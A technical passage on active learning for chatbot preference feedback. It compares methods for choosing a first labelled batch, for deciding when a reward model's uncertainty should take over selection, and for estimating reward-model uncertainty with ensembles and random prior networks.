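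The bound also treats the pool as fixed, but a chatbot's pool changes during training. Each large change in the policy could bring back the first phase. In the last phase, disagreement between labellers would limit the gains from uncertainty sampling, as Mussmann and Liang's formula implies.

The evidence from text is thin, and some of it suggests that a model with few labels can choose well. In Settles's experiment with baseball and hockey posts, uncertainty sampling was already ahead after 30 labels, so any early phase in which it did harm was very short. Țifrea and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling can work with few labels when the classes are well separated, which is probably the case here because the two topics use different vocabulary. Aronsson and colleagues also used newsgroup posts, but when their selector started from nothing it used only the answers about pairs, not the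 text, so their result is not evidence about language features.

The phases therefore plausibly come in the same order for language, but the label counts are of no use outside the experiments that produced them, because changing only the features moved the first breakpoint almost tenfold on the same photographs. A direct test would apply typicality, coverage, uncertainty and random choice to one pool of preference comparisons, with fixed features from a language model, and check whether the rules overtake one another in the predicted order.

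## Choosing the first batch and deciding when the model takes over

Because there are no labels yet, most methods for choosing a first batch rely on the distances between examples in a pretrained model's features. These methods work badly if the features group examples by something unrelated to the labels, which is a real risk with chatbot feedback. Features that separate recipes from legal questions may contain little information about which of two recipes people will prefer.

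### Typical examples from separate clusters

Hacohen and colleagues designed TypiClust to put easy examples first, as their threshold theorem recommends. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool and use the values in its last hidden layer as features. For CIFAR-10 they used SimCLR. For text, an existing language model could supply the features.
2. Sort the pool into clusters. If people have already labelled $L$ examples and the next batch will contain $B$, make $L+B$ clusters. The labelled examples occupy at most $L$ of them, so at least $B$ clusters contain no label.
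3. From each of the $B$ largest clusters without a label, pick the example with the highest typicality.

Typicality is one divided by the average distance to the example's $K$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{Typicality}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in N_K(x)} \lVert x - x_i \rVert\right)^{-1}$$

Hacohen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 and found that other values gave similar results. They also checked that both halves of the method were necessary. Accuracy fell when they picked a random example from each cluster. It also fell when they picked the most typical examples without clustering, because those examples tend to be near-copies of one another.

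In their most striking result, from 2022, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only ten labels reached 93.2% accuracy when TypiClust chose the ten photographs, 39.4 percentage points more than with random choice. The training was semi-supervised, so the network also learned from thousands of unlabelled photographs. This helps to explain the large gap, because the network can apply one label to many similar photographs but can't learn to identify a class that has no label. Ten random photographs from ten equally common classes miss 3.5 classes on average, which limits accuracy to about 65%. Missing classes are only part of the explanation, though, since TypiClust also did much better than a random choice of one photograph per class.

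The gain is far smaller when the network learns only from the labelled examples. In *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2023) trained networks on only 200 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 34.1% when TypiClust chose the photographs and 31.8% when they were chosen at random. A company that trains its reward model only on labelled comparisons shouldn't expect a gain anywhere near 39 points.

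### Covering the pool within a fixed radius

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues proposed an alternative, ProbCover, in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022), which uses a fixed radius $\delta$ instead of clusters. Each labelled example covers everything within that distance, and the selector chooses examples to cover as much of the pool as possible with the labels available.

The method comes from a bound on the error of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example:

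$$\text{error} \le \big(1 - P(C)\big) + \big(1 - \pi(\delta)\big)$$

Here $P(C)$ is the share of the pool that the labelled examples cover. The purity $\pi(\delta)$ is the share of examples that have the same correct label as all their neighbours within $\delta$. The first term counts every example outside the covered area as an error. Inside that area, the classifier can be wrong only about examples that have a differently labelled neighbour within $\delta$, and the second term counts those. With 80% coverage and 95% purity, the error is at most 25%.

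A larger radius increases coverage but reduces purity. Coreset, an older method, covers the whole pool with the smallest radius possible. When there are few labels, the most remote examples determine that radius, so Coreset chooses outliers to label. ProbCover fixes the radius first and leaves some of the pool uncovered.

To choose a batch, ProbCover draws an arrow from each example to every example within $\delta$. It picks the example with the most outgoing arrows, deletes all arrows to the examples it now covers, and repeats until the batch is full. Finding the best batch would take too long for a large pool, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best batch's coverage.

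Choosing the radius is difficult because measuring purity requires labels. Yehuda and colleagues instead sort the pool into as many clusters as there are classes and treat each cluster as a provisional label. They then choose the largest radius within which at least 95% of examples have neighbours only from their own cluster. Preference comparisons have no equivalent number of classes, so a developer would have to use another number, such as the number of topics in the prompts, and would have less reason to trust the resulting radius.

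In *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024) replaced the sharp cutoff at distance $\delta$ in ProbCover's definition of coverage with a similarity that fades gradually with distance. They report that their algorithm, MaxHerding, is much less sensitive to its settings than ProbCover and does better on several image datasets when few labels are available.

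### Ten points and three labels

Typicality and coverage often choose the same examples, but they differ in this small case. Ten examples have two features each, and the budget is three labels. Typicality uses the two nearest neighbours rather than twenty, because there are only ten points, and coverage uses a radius of 1.

| Example | Features | Typicality | Examples within distance 1, including itself |
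|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0.83 | 2 |
| B | (1, 1) | **1.00** | **4** |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.83 | 2 |
| D | (1, 2) | 0.83 | 2 |
| E | (3, 1) | 0.67 | 2 |
| F | (4, 1) | 0.50 | 2 |
| G | (8, 1) | 0.67 | 2 |
| H | (9, 1) | **1.00** | **3** |
| I | (10, 1) | 0.67 | 2 |
| J | (5, 8) | 0.14 | 1 |

TypiClust makes three clusters (A to F, G to I, and J alone) and picks the most typical member of each, so people label B, H and J. ProbCover also starts with B, which covers four examples, and H, which covers three. Its third pick is E or F, because either would cover two more examples, while J would cover only itself. ProbCover's picks cover nine of the ten examples, compared with eight for TypiClust's.

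There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten examples. Only 18 of them include a member of every cluster, and 39 leave out all of A to F or all of G to I. On average, three random examples cover 5.6 of the ten.

The better choice depends on labels that nobody has yet. If each cluster has its own label, a classifier that copies the nearest labelled example gets all ten prompts right after TypiClust and nine after ProbCover, misclassifying only J. But if E and F have a different label from A to D, the classifier gets eight right after TypiClust and still gets nine after ProbCover. And if J is a garbled prompt unlike anything users will send again, TypiClust has wasted a third of the budget on it. Clustering is therefore better for a developer who suspects that small groups matter, and a fixed radius is better for one whose pool contains many junk prompts.

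### First batches of text

TypiClust's success with photographs does not carry over well to text. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DEUCE*, compared ways of choosing the first batch for six text classification tasks, including film reviews, news stories and questions. All the methods supplied training examples for the same language model, RoBERTa-base. The table gives its average accuracy over the six tasks, with ten repetitions of each:

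| Number of labels | Random | Highest entropy | TypiClust | DEUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 57.2% | 46.1% | 58.9% | 71.2% |
| 64 | 68.9% | 56.1% | 70.3% | 77.3% |
| 128 | 76.6% | 62.5% | 76.3% | 81.1% |

TypiClust was barely better than random choice overall, but on the questions it was 7 points worse with 32 labels. Selecting by entropy did worst. On encyclopedia articles in 14 classes, the 128 articles it chose left out at least one class, and accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 95.0% for random choice.

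DEUCE, Guo and colleagues' own method, uses the pretrained model for more than measuring distances between texts. It puts each document into a template with two blanks, roughly "This sentence means *blank*. Its category is *blank*." The model's internal values at the first blank represent what the text means, and those at the second represent the class it seems to belong to. DEUCE compares the second set with similar values for each class name to give every class a provisional score before anyone labels any documents.

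The scores run from 0 to 1 and don't have to add up to 1. If $\hat{y}_j$ is a document's score for class $j$, its uncertainty is

$$u = -\log\Big(\max_j \hat{y}_j \prod_{l \ne j} (1 - \hat{y}_l)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is high when the document fits exactly one class well. With two classes, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give an uncertainty of 0.33, and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.71. Scores of 0.1 and 0.05 give 2.35, so a document that fits neither class also counts as uncertain. Ordinary probabilities would not show this, because they have to add up to 1 even when no class fits.

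DEUCE then links each document to its nearest neighbours in meaning and, separately, to its nearest neighbours in provisional class scores. It merges the two networks and gives extra weight to pairs that are close in both. Within dense groups, it adds part of each document's uncertainty to that of its neighbours, so an isolated document's uncertainty does not increase. Finally, it builds several candidate batches by repeatedly adding the document farthest from those already in the batch, and keeps the batch with the highest total uncertainty.

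Guo and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from an earlier study that used the same training set-up, rather than rerunning those methods. DEUCE beat the best of the other methods by 2.8 points with 32 labels and 0.9 with 128, much less than its lead over random choice. It needs only modest computing time. In the run they timed, choosing the batch took 81 seconds and training on it took 209.

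DEUCE is hard to use for chatbot feedback mainly because it needs meaningful class names. A language model can infer a lot about which articles belong in a class called "sports" or "business", but almost nothing about which pairs of replies belong in one called "the first reply is better". A company could use prompt topics as the classes to get a varied batch, but the uncertainty score would then measure how hard a prompt's topic is to identify, which has no obvious connection with how hard its replies are to compare.

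### A provisional ranking before any comparisons

Another approach gives the selector something to start from before people answer any questions. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) does this for pairwise comparisons of bank clients, football players, countries, households and students.

One method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the items in a dataset vary most, and scores each item by its position along that direction. In household data, for example, income, education and housing quality tend to rise together, so the score is a rough index of welfare. The method then draws pairs of items, favouring those that the score describes well, and labels the higher-scoring item in each pair as the preferred one. No person is needed to provide these pseudo-labels. A model trains on them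 before uncertainty sampling begins to choose pairs for labelling.

Before seeing any real labels, the model predicted between 79% and 87% of preferences correctly, depending on the dataset. Fayazbakhsh and colleagues then added labels in steps of 50, from 50 to 800, and averaged the results over 40 runs. The labels came from a simulated judge that chose between items with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. They report that their model was clearly more accurate on all five datasets than two models trained from scratch, one using random selection and the other uncertainty sampling.

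This experiment gives good evidence for the head start but very little for the selection that follows. None of the three models combined pseudo-labels with random choice, so the advantage may have come entirely from the pseudo-labels. The paper also has a safeguard that hardly does anything. It is meant to reduce the number of pseudo-labelled pairs when the index describes the data badly, using

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{n k}{1 + \alpha \sigma_r^2} \right\rfloor$$

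where $n$ is the number of items, $k$ is at least 1, $\sigma_r^2$ measures how much of the variation the index misses, and $\alpha$ is at most 0.0001. The features all have a variance of 1, so $\sigma_r^2$ cannot exceed the number of features. With 100 features, even a useless index would reduce the number of pseudo-labels by less than 1%. A pool of 10,000 items would still yield at least 9,900 of them, and the first 50 real labels would have little chance of correcting a bad start.

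For chatbot replies, a bad start is quite likely. Most features of a household are related to its welfare, but the features of a reply reflect its subject, style and length as well as its quality. The direction of greatest variation might well be length, in which case the pseudo-labels would teach the model the length bias from the earlier example. A developer also has to decide which end of the direction is the good one. People's judgments on a few dozen random comparisons would show whether the direction tracks quality and, if so, which end is better. If people agree with the pseudo-labels only about half the time, the company should discard them.

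### How long a good first batch helps

A well-chosen first batch can give a lasting advantage or only an early one. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi, 2026) reports an experiment that can tell these apart, because its main conditions differed only in the first batch. The task was to find and name objects in photographs from two collections, one of aerial images and one of aquarium animals.

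To choose the first batch of 50 images, they used YOLO-World, a large pretrained object detector, to extract features for regions of each image. They grouped the regions into twice as many clusters as there were classes. They then picked images one at a time, preferring those whose regions were spread evenly over the clusters and that made the labelled set as a whole more even. In later cycles, they used an uncertainty rule to choose images, regardless of how the first batch had been selected.

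| Collection | First batch | Accuracy after the first batch | Accuracy four cycles later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial images | Random | 37.2 | 56.4 |
| Aerial images | Clustered | 43.8 | 56.9 |
| Aquarium | Random | 25.2 | 39.6 |
| Aquarium | Clustered | 29.1 | 40.8 |

Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model finds objects and names them correctly. The clustered batch gave a lead of 6.6 points on the aerial images. The lead was 7.9 points two cycles later but only 0.5 at the end, far less than the variation between runs. DEUCE's lead over random choice similarly fell from 14 points with 32 labels to 4.5 with 128.

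A well-chosen first batch therefore helps most when the developer will soon run out of budget. If there is money for many more rounds, a random first batch eventually does nearly as well, and it is also an unbiased sample of the pool.

Mirzaee and colleagues also tried hiding the quarters of each image in which the pretrained model detected few objects. After the first batch, this variant scored 29.1 on the aerial images, 8 points below random choice. But it also gave people fewer objects to label, and it beat random choice when the researchers compared the methods by the number of labelled objects. Developers likewise have to compare selection methods at equal labelling effort, because 100 long legal answers take far more work to label than 100 short ones.

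### Testing whether to switch

At some point the model's own uncertainty should take over. Hacohen and Weinshall's method, SelectAL, looks for the right moment in labels that people have already provided. It asks which kind of example the learner would miss most:

1. Make three copies of the labelled set. From one, remove the most typical 5% of examples, from another the least typical 5%, and from the third a random 5%. Take the same number from each class, and at least one.
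2. Train the learner separately on each copy and measure its accuracy on validation examples.
3. Find the copy with the lowest accuracy. If it is the one without typical examples, those were the most useful, so choose the next batch with a method suited to few labels, such as ProbCover. If it is the one without atypical examples, switch to a method that uses the model's uncertainty. If it is the third copy, choose the next batch at random.

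SelectAL is a practical version of the threshold test. It estimates the value of easy and hard labels by removing some of the existing ones, without collecting more.

The choice of which examples to remove must not depend on the trained model. When Hacohen and Weinshall removed the examples picked by BADGE, a rule that selects examples that would change the model in large and varied ways, accuracy always fell less than with random removal, even at budgets where BADGE was a good way to choose new examples. They suggest that examples no longer appear valuable once the model has trained on them. Typicality doesn't have this problem because it ignores the labels.

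In their experiments on three image collections, SelectAL always moved in the same direction, from typical examples to a short period of random choice and then to BADGE. Their results also show what a wrong decision costs. Here is the accuracy of each rule with few, moderate and many labels:

| Collection | Total labels | Random | ProbCover | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 31.8% | **35.1%** | 31.3% |
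| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 76.0% | 76.1% | **76.5%** |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 87.2% | 87.1% | **88.1%** |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 5.3% | **8.2%** | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 39.9% | **40.0%** | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37,000 | 60.7% | 61.4% | **61.9%** |
| ImageNet-50 | 200 | 9.3% | **11.4%** | 9.4% |
| ImageNet-50 | 8,000 | **61.8%** | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet-50 | 30,000 | 79.8% | 77.7% | **80.8%** |

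Switching to BADGE at 200 labels loses ProbCover's entire benefit of 2 to 4 points, leaving accuracy roughly equal to that of random choice. Keeping ProbCover too long lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and on ImageNet-50 it ends up 2.1 points below random choice. In the middle rows, all three rules are within a point of one another, so the exact switching point matters very little if it falls in that range. A project with a budget of a few hundred labels may never need to switch.

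SelectAL needs validation labels and enough training labels that it can remove some and still train a useful model. It also trains at least three extra models per round, or 57 over the 19 selection rounds of the earlier example, not counting repetitions. Hacohen and Weinshall consider the extra time negligible. That is reasonable for training a small classifier on fixed features, but not for retraining a large reward model from scratch each round.

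Noise is the more serious problem. Removing 5% of the labels changes accuracy only slightly, and with 500 validation examples the sampling error on an accuracy of 50% is about 2 points. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, tried to replicate SelectAL and got very inconsistent answers about whether a budget was low or high. Their version was also much less accurate than the published results. Hacohen and Weinshall had not released their code, so the failure may be due to differences in implementation, but a developer who has only the paper would face the same difficulty. Repeating the test with different random seeds, and in two consecutive rounds, would be safer than switching on the basis of a single result.

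### A gradual handover

Uncertainty Herding, Bae and colleagues' own method, avoids the decision by using a single formula throughout and adjusting it as labels accumulate. The formula is a weighted form of coverage:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\, \max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x')$$

The sum runs over the $N$ examples in the pool, and $S$ is the set of examples already labelled or chosen. The similarity $k_\sigma(x, x') = e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x') \rVert^2/\sigma^2}$ uses features $g$ from a pretrained model. It is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as their features get further apart, with $\sigma$ setting the distance scale. $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x_n$. The selector adds the candidate that increases the total most, then repeats until the batch is full.

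If the uncertainty is the same everywhere, the formula measures plain coverage and the method is identical to MaxHerding. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, each chosen example covers only itself, and the best batch consists of the most uncertain examples. Bae and colleagues move from the first case to the second by adjusting two settings before every round:

- The temperature $\tau$ divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, so a high temperature pulls all the predictions towards equal odds. To choose it, they hold back part of the labelled set and look for the value at which the model's stated confidence best matches its accuracy. A model with few labels is rarely accurate, so the temperature comes out high and the uncertainties are almost equal.
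- The radius $\sigma$ is the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. It shrinks as the labelled set fills up.

Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.5 and five close neighbours that are equally uncertain, and another has an uncertainty of 0.9 but no neighbours. If the similarity between neighbours is 0.8, the first candidate adds $0.5 + 5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2.5$ to the sum and the second adds 0.9. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the similarity falls. Once it is below 0.16, the second candidate scores higher, so the selector switches to it without anyone having to schedule the switch in advance.

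A high temperature also offers some protection against confident mistakes. In the example of rude chatbot replies, the model gave a stage villain's lines a 99.6% chance of being rude. If uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities, those lines have an uncertainty of 0.008 and almost no weight in the formula. At a temperature of 5, the prediction falls to 75% and the uncertainty rises to 0.5, so a group of 300 such replies has substantial weight. This protection ends if the temperature drops before anyone has labelled one of them, which could easily happen because the held-back labels contain no villain's lines either.

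Bae and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the others in nearly all their tests on five image collections, with both few and many labels. With fixed settings instead of adjusted ones, the same formula did worse than MaxHerding when labels were scarce and worse than margin sampling when they were plentiful. Whether these results hold for preference comparisons is an open question.

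The method needs less compute than SelectAL because it trains only one extra model per round, to set the temperature. It also compares each candidate with the whole pool, which means computing 2.5 billion similarities for a pool of 50,000 examples. That is manageable on modern hardware, and a developer could reduce the number by using a random sample of the pool.

Setting $\sigma$ to the smallest distance in the labelled set is a weakness for chatbot data, because users often send near-identical prompts and one such pair is enough to bring $\sigma$ close to zero. The selector would then switch to uncertainty sampling in the first round, when the model has barely started learning. Removing near-duplicates first, or using a low percentile of the distances instead of the minimum, should prevent this.

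### Signs of a wrong switch

If the model takes over selection too early, the problem is visible in the chosen examples before it affects accuracy. The batch comes from only a few clusters, as happened when entropy-based selection missed whole classes of encyclopedia articles. A developer can count the clusters each batch reaches and compare that number with the count for a random batch of the same size. If the number drops sharply after the switch, the developer should go back to selecting for coverage in the next batch.

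When a switch is overdue, the model already predicts people's labels on typical examples well. The developer can check this by recording the model's predictions for each batch before the labels arrive. In the two-region example, the flip came when the error on easy examples was about 2%. The error on preference comparisons will not get that low, because people disagree. If two people agree on 75% of typical comparisons, and all the comparisons are equally contentious, even a perfect model would predict one person's choice only about 85% of the time. The developer can therefore look for accuracy on typical comparisons that has stopped rising somewhere near that ceiling.

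### Which method to use

The table applies these results to common situations. The rows about chatbot feedback are extrapolations, since nearly all the experiments were on photographs, text classification or tabular data.

| What the developer knows | First batch | Sign that the model can take over |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained features are good and small groups matter | TypiClust | The model predicts new typical labels about as well as disagreement between people allows |
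| The features are good but the pool contains a lot of junk | ProbCover or MaxHerding | The same |
| The task is to sort text into classes with meaningful names | DEUCE | Every class has labels, and uncertain examples are spread over many clusters |
| Most features measure the same underlying quality | Random comparisons to check the pseudo-labels, then the warm-up | People agree with the pseudo-labels much more than half the time |
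| Nobody has checked whether the features relate to the labels | Random | Accuracy on a random sample is high, and the model's confidence matches it |
| There are a few hundred labels and retraining is cheap | Continue with the current method while running SelectAL | Removing atypical examples does the most damage, in repeated runs and in two consecutive rounds |
| The total budget is unknown and the pool has no near-duplicates | Uncertainty Herding | None needed, but the temperature should fall as accuracy rises |
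| People often disagree, even on easy comparisons | Random, or coverage if the budget is very small | Possibly none, as uncertainty sampling may never save many labels |

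## Getting a usable uncertainty estimate from a reward model

A reward model should take over selection only if labels can reduce most of its uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty in preference data can't be reduced this way. For example, if people split evenly over two poems, a reward model that has learned this will still predict about 0.5 for the pair, and a rule that selects pairs with predictions near 0.5 will keep sending such pairs to labellers.

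### Separating disagreement from ignorance

Suppose a company trains three reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. For three candidate pairs, they predict these probabilities that the first reply wins (entropy and information in bits):

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
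| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 0.020 |

Uncertainty sampling uses only the average, so it ranks A and B equally and C last. The measures in the last two columns rank B first and A last, because the models' predictions differ most for B, slightly for C and not at all for A.

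*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out the two standard ways to split the total. With $K$ models, predictions $p_k$ and average $\bar{p}$, they are

$$H(\bar{p}) = \Big[H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)\Big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

In both lines, the first term on the right is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. For pair B, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.107 epistemic and 0.143 aleatoric. For pair A, all 0.25 is aleatoric.

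The epistemic term in the entropy version is the BALD score, which measures how much a label would reveal about which model is right. Before anyone labels pair B, the company has no reason to favour any of the three models, so each has a weight of one third. If a person prefers the first reply, the weights become 7%, 33% and 60%, with the third model weighted most because it gave that outcome the highest probability. The same answer on pair A would leave all three weights at one third.

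Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, explain why total uncertainty works for choosing examples in some tasks but not in reward modeling. In many datasets, the noise is about the same for every example, so the examples with the most total uncertainty also have the most epistemic uncertainty. In the preference data they studied, the noise varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to outweigh the epistemic uncertainty.

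The company should measure disagreement in the predicted probabilities rather than in the rewards. Three models might score the two replies in a pair at 1 and 0, at 6 and 5, and at −4 and −5. The gap is always one point, so all three predict a 0.73 probability that the first reply is preferred, yet the standard deviation of each reply's reward is 5. *RewardUQ* recommends preventing such offsets with a training penalty that keeps every model's rewards centred on zero. Computing each model's probability before taking the variance across models also works, because the offset cancels within each model.

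Some reward models have a second output that predicts the variance of each reward. This output usually estimates label noise rather than the model's own uncertainty, so using it to choose comparisons would send people the most contentious ones.

### An ensemble that did not beat random choice

Gleave and Irving tested these ideas on a language model in 2022. They knew of no earlier attempt to choose comparisons actively for a fine-tuned language model. The task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. For training, they treated about 93,000 human comparisons from an earlier project as an unlabelled pool.

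Each reward model in the ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters. The final layer was replaced with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and the whole network was then fine-tuned. To make the members differ further, each comparison had a weight of 2 or 0, chosen at random for each member, so each member trained on a different half of the data.

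The selector revealed 4,096 labels in total. For each one, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the best according to one of three rules:

- Uncertainty picked the comparison with a predicted probability nearest to 0.5.
- Thompson sampling picked a member of the ensemble at random, then took the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward.
- Variance picked the comparison on which the members' probabilities differed most.

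None of the three did significantly better than random choice over five random seeds. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

The first rule's failure is unsurprising. Even when trained on all the comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with only 62% of human labels. For a final error of 38%, Mussmann and Liang's formula gives a saving of between 0.7 and 1.3 times, so uncertainty sampling could hardly have helped. The variance rule should have avoided this problem by ignoring noise, so its failure needs another explanation.

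Gleave and Irving tested an ensemble's uncertainty estimates directly. They first trained a reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on part of the data, using labels from the oracle. Because they knew the oracle's exact probability for every comparison, they could compute the ensemble's true error, free of label noise, as the divergence between the two predictions. They then checked whether comparisons where the ensemble's predictions had high variance also had high error, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

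The correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. Larger language models did slightly better. Training members on different halves of the data seemed to help a little, but the difference was within the margin of error. The average predictions were well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, it won about 70% of the time. But good calibration is not evidence that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is good, because a model that predicted 0.5 for every pair would be perfectly calibrated if the two summaries were in random order.

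Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. They contrast this with 2017 work by Christiano and others, in which the reward models started from scratch and a similar variance rule saved labels in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

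Their numbers are also evidence of a second cause, noise in the variance estimate. With three members, the estimate's typical error is as large as the variance itself if the predictions are roughly bell-shaped. With 42 members, it falls to about 22% of the variance. Some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 probably came from reducing this noise. Gleave and Irving thought that thousands of members might be enough, but little of this noise is left to remove after 42, so the remaining shortfall was more likely due to mistakes that the members shared.

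They noted that the experiment may underestimate active learning, because the selector could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and newly generated pairs might have been more informative. They also tested only summarisation, where random choice may be unusually hard to beat, and the model is tiny by 2026 standards. The oracle test is still useful because it separates a bad uncertainty estimate from a bad rule for using it.

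### Fixed random functions

If the members are too alike, one remedy is to build in a difference that training cannot remove. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this for agents that learn by trial and error. Each member $k$ predicts the sum of two networks:

$$f_k(x) = g_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x)$$

The *prior network* $p_k$ has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the *difference network* $g_{\theta_k}$, until the sum of the two networks fits the labels. Where labels are plentiful, each difference network cancels out its own prior, so the members agree. Where labels are scarce, training doesn't force this cancellation, and the random priors make the members' predictions differ.

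The earlier example, in which reply length explained all of the first 20 comparisons, shows the effect. Suppose a reward model has two features, length and correctness, and the two replies in each of those comparisons were equally correct. The labels then contain no information about correctness, so if an ordinary ensemble starts with weights near zero, every member's weight on correctness stays near zero. For two replies of the same length, one right and one wrong, every member predicts about 0.5. This looks like pair A, a settled tie, although the members were trained on no information about correctness.

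Suppose three members have fixed prior weights of 2.2, 0 and −2.2 on correctness. Training fits the weight on length as before and does not change the weight on correctness. For the same two replies, the members predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, as in pair B, so the variance rule would select them for labeling.

The priors help less when the model is confidently wrong. If the wrong answer is also 150 words longer, length alone gives it a three-point lead, and the members predict that it will win with probabilities of about 0.69, 0.95 and 0.99. The variance of these predictions is 0.018, well above that of a settled tie but far below that of pair B. The selector would eventually request a label for this pair, whereas uncertainty sampling would rank it near the bottom.

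Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, the method gives exactly the right uncertainty if each ensemble member also trains on labels with a little random noise added. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. They also identified a flaw in dropout, an alternative that requires less compute. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and treats the resulting predictions as an ensemble's. Copying every example in the labelled set a hundred times would not change the spread of these predictions, so dropout cannot distinguish one comparison from a hundred that agree.

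In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) applied a related design to chatbot feedback. Their reward model was an *epistemic neural network*. This kind of network has an extra input, the epistemic index, which determines which of many plausible reward functions it computes. The reward model took its features from the last layer of Gemini Nano, a small Google model that they kept frozen. They penalised each reward function for moving away from its random starting weights, rather than adding separate prior networks. The penalty also preserves differences between the functions, but Osband and colleagues had found that separate priors worked significantly better in their own tasks.

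Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, returned to separate priors. Their reward model begins with the main body of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the backbone, which turns a prompt and response into a list of features. Several small networks then read those features:

- One network gives the ordinary reward estimate. It trains together with the backbone.
- A hundred prior networks have random weights and never train.
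- A hundred difference networks train on the comparisons, but their training leaves the backbone unchanged.

An index of 0 selects the ordinary estimate, and an index from 1 to 100 selects the sum of one prior and its difference network. Together, the extra networks add well under 5% to the parameter count, so a hundred members need far fewer parameters than a hundred fine-tuned copies. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and the selector picks the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the hundred members.

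The design also lets the selector choose pairs before any labels arrive, because random functions of the same features give similar values to similar responses and different values to different ones. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, which used the untrained networks, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." At this stage the variance measures diversity, like the distances used to choose a first batch. It gradually comes to measure ignorance as labels accumulate, so no one has to decide when to switch from one measure to the other.

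The evidence that these variances track error is indirect. Online training did best with this selector, but the labels came from a larger reward model that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which human labellers do not. Unlike Gleave and Irving, Asghari and colleagues don't report the correlation between variance and error.

The members also share one backbone. If its features barely encode whether a citation is real or invented, all hundred members will give the two similar scores, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that uncertainty is low. Fixed priors help where labels are missing, but they don't make up for features the backbone lacks.

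*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result with an ensemble of small networks on a frozen backbone. A large language model judged the pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pair for each prompt raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. But when they trained a chatbot on the same comparisons with DPO, its average score rose by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. An uncertainty estimate can therefore slightly improve the reward model while selecting poor training data for the policy. Their selection rule also computed its bounds from each response's own uncertainty, so the offset problem described above could affect it unless training kept the rewards centred.

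### Measuring information in the last layer

A single reward model can also provide an uncertainty estimate if its reward is a weighted sum of features. For a network, the features are the values in the last hidden layer. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ the predicted probability that the first wins. The *Fisher information* in a set of comparisons is

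$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

This matrix, derived from the Bradley–Terry formula, is the curvature of the training loss. When the loss is sharply curved, only a narrow range of weights fits the labels. The product $d_i d_i^{\top}$ shows which features comparison $i$ tests, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is high when the outcome is hard to predict. With enough labels, the inverse of $\mathcal{I}$ approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

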